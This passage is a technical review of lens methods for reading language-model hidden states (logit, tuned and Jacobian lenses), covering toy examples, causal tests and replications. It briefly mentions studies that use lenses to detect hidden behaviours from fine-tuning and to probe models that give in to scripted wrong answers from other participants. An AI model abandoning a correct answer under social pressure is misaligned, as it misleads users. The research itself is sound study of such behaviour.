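The transfer penalty was larger from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than in the opposite direction. This may be because a translator can use a coordinate that is always large in place of an offset. If the first coordinate is always 20, multiplying it by 0.1 adds a constant 2 units in favour of "the", but those units vanish in a layer where the coordinate is near zero. A translator trained without the outlier has to put the constant into its offset, which stays the same wherever the translator is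 used. This explanation works only if the outlier does little harm to a translator trained without it, for example because the final gain on that dimension is small.

Translators also transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, when combined with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

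### Testing whether the model uses the same directions

A trained readout can learn to rely on patterns that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues first searched for the directions that matter most to the tuned lens. They removed a direction $v$ by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value, and measured how much the readout changed:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

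Here $f$ is the lens and $r(h, v)$ is the state after the removal. The search finds the direction with the largest effect, then the one with the largest effect among directions perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues call this causal basis extraction.

They then removed each direction from the model's actual hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, though the reverse did occur. Every direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, including some that barely affected the lens.

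In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens readout and the model's final output respond in the same way to changes in the hidden state. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most important directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from another random text. They then computed the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the log probabilities of the readout and of the final output, giving rare tokens less weight. This similarity, which they call stimulus-response alignment, increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

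These tests are good evidence that the translator doesn't rely on accidental patterns, but they don't establish that the readout correctly describes what a state represents.

### Translating a state or finishing the computation

Suppose the toy model has a fourth token, "France", which reads dimension 4. In the state $(0, 0, 1, 2)$, the logit lens ranks "France" first, at 57 percent. The later layers compute the capital, so the model outputs "Paris". A translator trained to match that output learns to move the value in dimension 4 to dimension 2, so the tuned lens shows "Paris" at 57 percent.

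The same matrix recovered a "Paris" stored in dimension 4 by translating what the layer already represented, but here it performs a computation that the model has not done yet. Both cases give the same output and therefore the same loss, so training does not favour translation over added computation.

The causal tests can't distinguish them either. Removing dimension 4 takes away the evidence for "Paris" from both the lens and the model, so their outputs change in the same way. The lens would pass both tests without ever showing "France" as the top token.

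*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence that real translators do this. Besides the prompt on which the tuned lens showed "red" but not "Mars", Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and checked how highly each lens ranked those concepts at any layer. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, one involving associations and the other rhyming poetry. The readout positions for those sets were a period and a line break, where the next token reveals little about the model's reasoning. On other prompts in the paper, the tuned lens showed the next letter of a protein sequence, or only blank space.

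The template lens, another method from the paper, also sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. It finds a direction for each word by comparing the states that come before that word with those that come before other words. Like the tuned lens, it fits a linear predictor to what the model is about to output. This suggests that the problem comes from fitting a readout to the output, not from some detail of how Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens.

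Their distillation loss does not prevent this. It only keeps the translator from learning facts absent from the model, so the translator can still supply facts that the layer doesn't yet represent. They do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 criticism, but their stated aim was never to list a model's intermediate concepts. Their software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the readout as the best prediction obtainable from a layer's state. In a forum note, william s suggested that the translator learns only what it needs to predict the output token, and that one could train a similar map to recover the input token instead.

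This casts doubt on some common conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that the tuned lens reveals factual information emerging much earlier than the logit lens suggests. If the tuned lens predicts "Paris" at an early layer, then a linear map can predict the answer from that layer's state. The state must therefore contain something that reliably leads to "Paris", but that could be just "France" and a request for a capital.

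Belrose and colleagues view each layer as making a small improvement to a running prediction. If layers did nothing else, the tuned lens would miss few intermediate steps. They tested this view on Pythia 6.9B by comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In every layer, at least 95 percent of updates pointed at least slightly against the gradient. The cosine similarities were far larger than chance would produce in 8.4 million dimensions, but they never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. By that measure, at most 0.25 percent of an update's squared length directly lowers the loss. The rest could include intermediate results that only later layers turn into a prediction.

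Gurnee and colleagues also tested each lens's direction for an intermediate word, such as "Mars", by removing it from the hidden state. On prompts that require several steps, removing the tuned lens's direction changed the output only about half as much as removing the Jacobian lens's direction. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.89 because Belrose and colleagues tested the directions that matter most to the whole readout, not the direction for a particular word. A lens can rely on the right directions overall and still attach the wrong word to them. Barez and colleagues describe both the logit lens and the tuned lens as almost useless for interventions.

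### Word frequencies supplied by the offset

The offset $b_\ell$ is the same for every text, so it can favour common words whatever the state contains. Suppose the toy model's last-layer states average about $(4, 1, 1, 1)$, and an early layer holds the much shorter state $(0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. The logit lens ranks "Paris" first with 61 percent, because normalization removes the state's length. Training might give the early layer an offset of $(4, 1, 1, 1)$, and the tuned lens would then read $(4, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1)$:

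| Lens | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12% | 61% | 27% |
| Tuned lens | 42% | 30% | 28% |

The offset alone causes the preference for "the". It also raises the scale factor, which shrinks the state's own contribution, as a large coordinate would.

Real hidden states grow severalfold with depth, so the offset for an early layer may well be longer than the state it is added to. Gurnee and colleagues found that the translators' matrices had almost no effect in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the offset, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. They concluded that the tuned lens predicted better in these layers only because of the offset, and that its predictions there did not depend on the input.

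The second conclusion may be too strong. Even if the matrix changes nothing, the state still reaches the readout and can change the ranking unless the offset is much larger. Figures from *Darkness Visible* show this for a different model. Always guessing the most common token would be right perhaps 4 or 5 percent of the time, so a constant guess could explain the tuned lens's 3.5 percent at the embedding. It is unlikely to explain the 9 percent after layer 0, where the lens must be using some information from the state. Training could also partly explain why the matrix hardly changes anything, if Gurnee and colleagues followed the original recipe, which starts from such a matrix and takes only 250 steps.

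If the tuned lens's offset encoded word frequency, it would play the same role as GPT-2's final normalization bias. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares that bias to logit adjustment, a technique for training classifiers when some categories are much more common than others. The bias is part of the model's computation in the last layer, but the tuned lens adds its offset at earlier layers, where the model may have nothing equivalent.

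Gupta and colleagues argue the opposite, that the early layers themselves favour common words. They used the public tuned lenses for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens, compared with about 33 percent of the model's final predictions. The model later replaced about 80 percent of these early top tokens. They concluded that a model's early predictions are statistical guesses, which it refines as it processes more context.

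They gave three reasons to think the lens was not causing this pattern. The first is that the lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average. But training pushes the lens toward this match whatever the hidden state contains. A lens that ignored the state and always output the model's average distribution would match perfectly, and it would rank the most common token first at every position.

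The second reason is that common tokens dominate only in the early layers, although every translator trains on the same loss. The offset explanation also predicts this pattern, because later states contain more information about the next word and so more often outweigh the constant preference.

The third and strongest reason comes from an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues trained new translators for Pythia-6.9B. They reduced the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This makes it unlikely that the loss simply gives frequent tokens too much weight. The result is weaker evidence about the offset, because it depends on how they reduced that contribution. If they mostly skipped positions where the model predicts "the", the translator would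 still learn about it from the remaining positions, because the model gives "the" some probability at many positions where another word ranks first.

A more direct test would apply the tuned lens to a layer's average hidden state, which would give the part of the readout that doesn't depend on the text. Comparing this with the readouts for individual texts would show how much each state adds. Removing the translator's constant offset, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would then help separate its effect from any preference for common words in the average state itself.

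Gupta and colleagues also checked the tuned lens with an experiment that doesn't use it. They took hidden states from a model that was judging whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model answered with a letter from A to D when the states were inserted in early layers, but with "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted beyond a certain layer. In three of the four models, this change occurred near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed the change too late, partly because it ranked "neutral" highly, which was not one of the options. These results support the tuned lens in middle layers, but they do not show where the common words in the earliest layers come from.

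Belrose and colleagues showed that a translator can add apparent meaning as well as word frequencies. They applied both lenses to vectors from the weight matrices of a small Pythia model and scored how similar the top-ranked tokens were in meaning. As a control, they did the same with randomly shuffled weights.

| Rows of the MLP output matrix | Real weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 |
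| Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The tuned lens doubled the scores for both the real weights and the meaningless ones, but the difference between the scores stayed at about 0.01. Without the meaningless weights as a control, one might conclude that the tuned lens had revealed much more structure in the real weights. Belrose and colleagues themselves warn against this mistake.

Training also adjusts how confident the readout is. An offset can add a constant to a dimension that doesn't directly affect any token's logit, which raises the scale factor and flattens the probabilities, much as entropy neurons do. So the entropy of a tuned-lens readout reflects both how clearly this state favours one word and how uncertain the final output usually is for similar states.

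### Later tests and uses

A lens that matches the model's output better is not always more useful. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the entropies, token ranks and similar features of each layer's readouts. On three Llama models and two sets of questions, the classifiers always did slightly worse with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions) was lower by 0.001 to 0.028. Liu and colleagues suggest that shifting and scaling the states adds no information about whether an answer is correct. They could not include Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 because no tuned lenses for them were publicly available.

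Researchers can train their own lens for a newer model. *What do your logits know?* used the original recipe to train lenses for models that answer questions about images. It trained the translators on text from the Pile, so their offsets reflect what later layers add on average when the model reads text. If that average differs when an image is present, the readouts may include a constant error that testing on more text would not detect.

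Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for hidden behaviours by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. They decode the differences with the logit lens and two versions of the Jacobian lens. A full tuned lens would suit this task poorly. Its offset cancels when one translated state is subtracted from another, so adding it to a difference would introduce a preference for certain words that fine-tuning did not produce. Using the tuned lens's matrix alone avoids this, but the matrix is still trained to predict the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that an affine map fitted by least squares agrees with the average derivative of the later layers if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, since they have outlier dimensions and massive activations.

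## The Jacobian lens: an averaged derivative before the same normalization

The tuned lens can show an answer that a layer has not computed yet, because its training rewards any map that predicts the output. The Jacobian lens also applies a matrix before the final normalization, but Gurnee and colleagues obtain this matrix by measuring how much the model's final state changes when an earlier state changes slightly, not by training it to predict.

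### An average response in place of the later layers

A small nudge to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final residual stream at that position and, through attention, at every later one. For a small enough nudge, the change is a matrix multiplied by the nudge. This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in final coordinate $i$ per unit of change in earlier coordinate $j$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, then applies the usual last steps:

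$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fit needs no labels, but it needs one backward pass per text for each coordinate of the final stream. The paper's pseudocode sums over the later positions $t'$ instead of averaging over all pairs of positions. For texts of 128 tokens, this makes the matrix 64.5 times as large, but the final normalization cancels this factor.

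The final state is the earlier state plus everything the later layers add, so the summed version splits into two parts:

$$J_\ell = I + \text{(average derivative of the later layers' updates)}$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$. The second part lets the Jacobian lens account for information that later layers move between dimensions. In an earlier example, a layer stored "Paris" in dimension 4, which the unembedding ignores, and the logit lens ranked "Rome" first for the state $(0, 0, 1, 2)$. If the later layers copy dimension 4 into dimension 2 in every text, $J_\ell$ has a 1 in row 2, column 4. The transported state $J_\ell h_\ell$ is then $(0, 2, 1, 2)$, and "Paris" ranks first with a probability of 56 percent.

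### What the model could say later

Because the average includes later positions, a high-ranking token is one that the state tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the token the model produced next, only in the last few layers.

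Hugging Face gives a smaller example from Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Averaging also weakens the effect of steps that the later layers perform only in some texts. In the version of the toy model where dimension 4 stands for "France", suppose the later layers turn "France" into "Paris" only when a text requires a capital city, which happens in one text in ten. The averaged derivative from dimension 4 to dimension 2 is then 0.1. The state $(0, 0, 1, 2)$ becomes $(0, 0.2, 1, 2)$, and "France" ranks first with 56 percent while "Paris" gets 11 percent. If the later layers performed this step in every text, the two words would tie. The Jacobian lens can therefore also show the result of a step that the model has not yet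 performed at the layer being read, but only if the model performs that step routinely.

Neel Nanda offers another reason in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A fitted map captures whatever tends to accompany a concept, while a derivative captures only the effects of changing it. Suppose attention in the last layers copies "Paris" from earlier in a text, and the state usually also contains "France" in such texts. A fitted map would learn to predict "Paris" from "France", but the derivative would be zero because changing "France" doesn't change what attention copies.

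Nanda also argues that an infinitesimal nudge leaves no room for further processing, which seems too strong. The derivative passes through every later MLP and includes the linear part of what each one computes, so steps specific to one text are lost mostly in the averaging.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the lens's advantage to its correction for changes in how successive layers represent the same information. Nanda attributes most of it to the inclusion of later tokens. He points to their tests of a version restricted to $t' = t$, which measures only the effect on the current position and, in his reading, only mildly outperformed the logit lens. In his example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. Gurnee and colleagues told him that the restricted version still looked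 better than the logit lens in earlier layers, which their scores may not capture because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer.

### Large coordinates in the transported state

The matrix shrinks a large coordinate only if the later layers respond to that coordinate's value. Suppose the toy model's first coordinate is 20 at a middle layer and 2 at the end, and the final gain on it is 0.5. The later layers could get from 20 to 2 in two ways:

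| What the later layers do | Transported state | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 18 in every text | (20, 2, 1, 1) | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Remove 90% of the coordinate's value | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 26% | 48% | 26% |

The model's final state is the same in both cases. But in the first case, the Jacobian lens gives the same readout as the logit lens because the derivative of a constant is zero. Swapping the two layers' averages would correct this readout. The tuned lens could also correct it with its offset, but the Jacobian lens has no offset.

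The Jacobian lens can also leave out constants that the gain compensates for. In another earlier example, gains of 8.2 made up for a last-layer coordinate that was always about 20, so the readout of an early state without that coordinate was overconfident. If the later layers add the 20 as a constant, the transported state also lacks it, and its readout is just as overconfident. A constant boost for common words would be missing for the same reason. These omissions may help explain why the lens predicts the next token so poorly. However, GPT-2's normalization bias still adds its fixed preference for common tokens after the division.

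Multiplying by $J_\ell$ doesn't help much at an attention sink either. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's transported state would be roughly −1,277.5 times one column of $J_\ell$ plus −787.8 times another, whatever the text. The readout should therefore be nearly constant, as with the logit lens. The two columns also mostly describe how ordinary tokens respond to changes in those coordinates.

The average also stops just before the final normalization, so it leaves out that step's derivative. Suppose the final state is $(20, 2, 1, 1)$ and the first coordinate rises to 21. With a gain of 0.5, the logit of "the" rises by only about 0.0007, because the scale factor grows along with the coordinate. Dividing by the old scale factor would give a rise of 0.05. The Jacobian lens does normalize the transported state, but the direction it assigns to each token, a row of $W_U J_\ell$, does not account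 for this change in scale. A direction can therefore give a lot of weight to a coordinate that barely affects the output.

Wang and Reid found that one coordinate dominates the matrix fitted to Mamba-2, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. In the middle layers, coordinate 2107 of the residual stream is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate. Row 2107 of the fitted matrix, one of 2,560, accounts for 12 to 34 percent of the matrix's overall size (its Frobenius norm). This row gives many tokens nearly parallel directions.

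Deleting row 2107 made the lens worse overall, even though the row looks like an artefact. Wang and Reid scored how highly the lens ranked known intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the row, the scores fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on three of six kinds of task, rose by 0.02 on one and hardly changed on the other two. A shared scale factor can't reorder tokens, so the large coordinate must have contributed something useful to the ranking.

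### Which positions to average over

Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians of individual positions and texts are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. They tried leaving out the first several positions, positions whose hidden state has an unusually large norm, and whole texts with unusually large Jacobians, and they tried replacing the mean with the median. Results on Sonnet 4.5 were fairly consistent across these variants. Skipping the first tokens brought no meaningful improvement, and the mean did slightly better than the median at recovering intermediate concepts.

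The choice of target mattered a little more. For Sonnet 4.5, they differentiate the state before the last block because including that block sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. They suggest that the last block mainly calibrates the next-token prediction.

Early positions mattered far more in GPT-2 Small. In the replication that found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens, the experimenter refitted the matrix on three different sets of positions. The median rank of the model's top prediction, averaged over the early layers, was 8,320 with every position included, 1,937 without the first 16 positions and 408 without the first 32.

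Massive activations could explain part of this. Suppose a layer creates one by squaring an input $x$ and multiplying by 1,000. At the first token, $x$ is 1, so the coordinate is 1,000 and its derivative with respect to $x$ is 2,000. At the other 127 positions, $x$ and the derivative are both 0. The average derivative is 15.6, compared with entries of 1 in the identity matrix, and it comes entirely from the first token. Unless later layers cancel the effect of a change in $x$ along with the coordinate itself, the matrix will amplify $x$ for ordinary tokens too. But GPT-2's massive activations are at the first token, so leaving out the first 16 positions should already have removed them. The further improvement from leaving out 32 must have some other cause.

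Other researchers usually skip some positions as a precaution. Nanda left out the first four tokens because of their high norms. Wang and Reid left out the first 16 positions and the last one, following the reference code.

Even with a careful fit, the lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Its token directions there lie in a small subspace, nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens. Normalization may contribute, because each block divides its input by the scale factor and early states have small norms. A perturbation of a given size therefore changes the normalized input more than it would later in the model. The response of the later layers could then outweigh the identity part of the matrix. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it.

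### Results on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens came first on all six, and the tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations, and substantial on translation, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. It beat both other lenses even when fitted to only ten texts.

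They also tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens finds. Deleting the direction for an intermediate concept in multi-step questions changed the output about twice as much as deleting the logit lens's direction. They also swapped the amounts of two concepts in the hidden state. Swapping "spider" and "ant" on a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs changed the answer from 8 to 6. These swaps produced the intended answer more often with the Jacobian lens than with either of the other lenses in all three Claude models tested.

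This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of words, though it doesn't make every readout reliable. Gurnee and colleagues say they couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so "blackmail", which is several tokens long, appeared only as "black".

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The GPT-2 experimenter, a self-described beginner, tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small. It gave the prediction a median rank between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens gave it a median rank in the thousands at early layers. On GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. Skipping the first 32 positions narrowed the gap on GPT-2 Small but did not close it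 at any layer.

The experimenter used AI to help write the code, but two checks make an error in the derivatives unlikely. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network to within one part in a million.

The small number of texts is not a convincing explanation either. The first fit used 30, but a second with 150 gave essentially the same result. Ten had been enough on Sonnet 4.5.

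The choice of test matters more. The Jacobian lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens on Claude, so its worse result on GPT-2 agrees with the original paper. This result provides little evidence about whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, and models with 124 and 355 million parameters may work through few unstated steps.

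A second test came closer to the method's purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the experimenter measured the probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance by 8 to 9 nats, giving the correct tokens probabilities several thousand times lower. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was 5 nats for the first of these tokens and about 7 for the others. This result is harder to dismiss, but log probabilities heavily penalize a readout that is confident and wrong, and nothing in the Jacobian lens calibrates its confidence. Many of the next five tokens in any text are also words like "of" and "the" rather than concepts. Comparing the ranks of content words would have been fairer.

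The replication also shows that a rank test can easily mislead. Its sparse matrix, whose entries belonged to two outlier dimensions, beat the logit lens on this test at most layers, though it predicted almost nothing except filler. If a matrix passes on only two coordinates, and these have similar values for most tokens, the transported state points in almost the same direction every time. The readout is then a nearly fixed list of tokens, which can still score well if those tokens are common.

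A simple control would be to rank the tokens by GPT-2's bias logits alone. If a lens can't beat this ranking, its results are not evidence that it reads anything from the hidden state. The full Jacobian lens might well fail this test at early layers. At layer 0, subtracting the bias logits worsened its median rank from 2,759 to 40,992 out of 50,257, while a random ordering would give about 25,000.

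### Replications on larger models

Nanda and two colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts, and had to write new test questions that this model could answer. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in translation and misspelled words, and swapping concepts in the translation task changed the model's answers. Scores on associations were low, but Nanda counts this as a success because related words ranked far higher than others. The lens failed on poetry and arithmetic, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

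Exchanging the answers to multi-step facts, such as "Paris", always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concepts, such as "France", although the tests looked successful at first. The directions for a country and its capital may be related, so that changing one partly changes the other. If so, the test does not show that the model reasons through the intermediate step. Nanda still considers the paper's core claims replicated, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

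Wang and Reid ran the original six tasks on other models, with 1,000 texts per fit. These are their scores for recovering intermediate concepts from the residual stream:

| Task | Pythia-2.8B: logit | Pythia-2.8B: tuned | Pythia-2.8B: Jacobian | Mamba-2: logit | Mamba-2: Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.470 | 0.379 | 0.475 |
| Translation | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.324 | 0.449 | 0.362 |
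| Arithmetic | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.736 | 0.647 | 0.460 |
| Poetry | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Associations | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| Misspelled words | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.377 | 0.292 | 0.303 |

The Jacobian lens's advantage varies a good deal from model to model. It scored highest on every task on Pythia, an open transformer far smaller than Claude, so the method does not require a frontier model. An earlier fit with only 16 texts scored almost the same. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on five of the six tasks on Pythia, whereas the logit lens did better on Claude. On Mamba-2, the Jacobian lens scored highest on only three tasks. On Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, it beat the logit lens on just one.

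In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting test data. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", without naming the country. After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer. When the model then gave in, Ni and Zou measured how often the original country was still among the lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country or other control.

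With the Jacobian lens, the result was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 with the logit lens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens reached only 0.03. The comparison is most convincing for Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma, because for the other two models Ni and Zou had chosen layers where the Jacobian lens was already ahead on practice questions.

The cutoff of 100 tokens accounts for much of the difference. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens also ranked the original country above the control, about as clearly as the Jacobian lens did in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma. In those two models, the logit lens also detected the country, but it ranked so many unrelated tokens higher that someone reading only the top of the list would miss it.

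## Which findings depend on the choice of readout

Papers that use a lens usually report results from only one. Where researchers have compared several, some conclusions changed and others held.

### The layer at which an answer appears

An answer can appear many layers earlier with one lens than with another. On the "Mars" prompt, for example, the tuned lens showed Claude's answer "red" at least 20 layers before the plain logit lens did.

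Datta and colleagues argue that models correctly count how often a letter occurs in a word, then suppress that count in the last layers. On 10,000 prompts split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, the models did little better than guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1". Yet classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers.

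The evidence for suppression comes partly from logit-lens probabilities. For about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the right count, and found that it widened in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 percent in LLaMA3.2-3B.

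Such a gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the logit of "1" exceeds those of "2" and "3" by 1 in every layer. If the three digits share 1 percent of the probability in a middle layer, the gap between "1" and "2" is 0.4 percentage points. If they share all of it in the last layer, the gap is 36 points, although the logit differences haven't changed. Selecting prompts with wrong answers also guarantees a positive gap in the last layer. Tracking the difference between the digits' logits would avoid the first problem.

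In another experiment, Datta and colleagues used logit differences to measure the effect of copying parts of the computation from one prompt into the run for an altered prompt. Copying the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely, with an effect 10 to 15 percent as large as the difference between the two prompts. This is evidence of some suppression, and it doesn't depend on reading a middle layer through the unembedding. But the classifiers were also less accurate at the last token of the prompt, so the count may not fully reach the position where the model answers.

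The late shift toward "1" might well appear earlier with a different lens. If the last layers favour "1" in every text, the tuned lens would include that preference from the first layers, while the plain lens shows it only in the last ones. Datta and colleagues' lens results come from the plain lens, so this remains a prediction.

### The language a model passes through

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7 percent English, uses English as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". At each layer, they compared the logit-lens probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower".

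In the first 40 layers of the 80-layer model, neither word had noticeable probability and the readout was almost uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together.

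Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final Chinese output would remove the English stage they were looking for.

If all middle-layer states share a direction that favours English tokens, this constant component could explain why "flower" appears in English. It can't explain why that particular word appears, since the right word changes from prompt to prompt. Wendler and colleagues' map of the states fits the idea of a shared direction, because states that favoured the right English word seemed to favour English tokens in general. The flat readouts in the first half could mean either that the model has not yet computed the concept or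 that the unembedding can't decode it.

Later studies of the same question use different readouts, which makes them hard to compare. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) looks at the top-ranked token while a model writes ordinary sentences. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding without normalizing it, adds up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages, and applies a threshold of 0.1. Without normalization, a language could pass the threshold in later layers just because the hidden states have larger norms there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated.

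*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives direct evidence that changing the lens can change the apparent language. He, Shen and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses to English or Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens, as a range across four layers.

| Model | Text used to fit the two lenses | Different top tokens |
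|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two samples of the same language | 1–10% |

For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed its Chinese name, 伦敦. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, most readouts across the layers were in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. Gurnee et al. had taken English tokens on a Chinese prompt as a sign that Claude's intermediate computation runs in English. The result from He et al. makes that inference unsafe.

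We would expect this disagreement from an averaged derivative. In Chinese text, later layers routinely turn concepts into Chinese words, so a lens fitted to such text includes part of that step. The meaning of the readout is more stable than its language. He and colleagues split each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. Even where the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both tokens' scores in 44 percent of cases for Qwen and about 60 percent for Ministral.

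The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this does not refute Wendler and colleagues' result. But it does mean that a Jacobian lens fitted to English can't confirm that result.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested the English-first account by intervening on a model's hidden states. They chose sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the last position of the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence.

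In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying states from prompts that asked for English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whichever sentence the states came from. The sentence began to matter at layer 17, where the matching state improved translations by 4.4 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy after copying the matching state rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, compared with 26 percent for the control. Switches to languages such as Chinese and Hindi mostly began at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and broadly the same in a logit-lens analysis.

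This is good evidence that the order is not just an artefact of the unembedding. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch at layer 16 shows that the state specifies English by then, not that a prompt asking for Chinese passes through English. The later switches to other languages support the account more directly, but they succeeded less often. At most 44 percent of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, and only 12 percent switched between Norwegian and Swedish.

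### Entropy and confidence before the last layer

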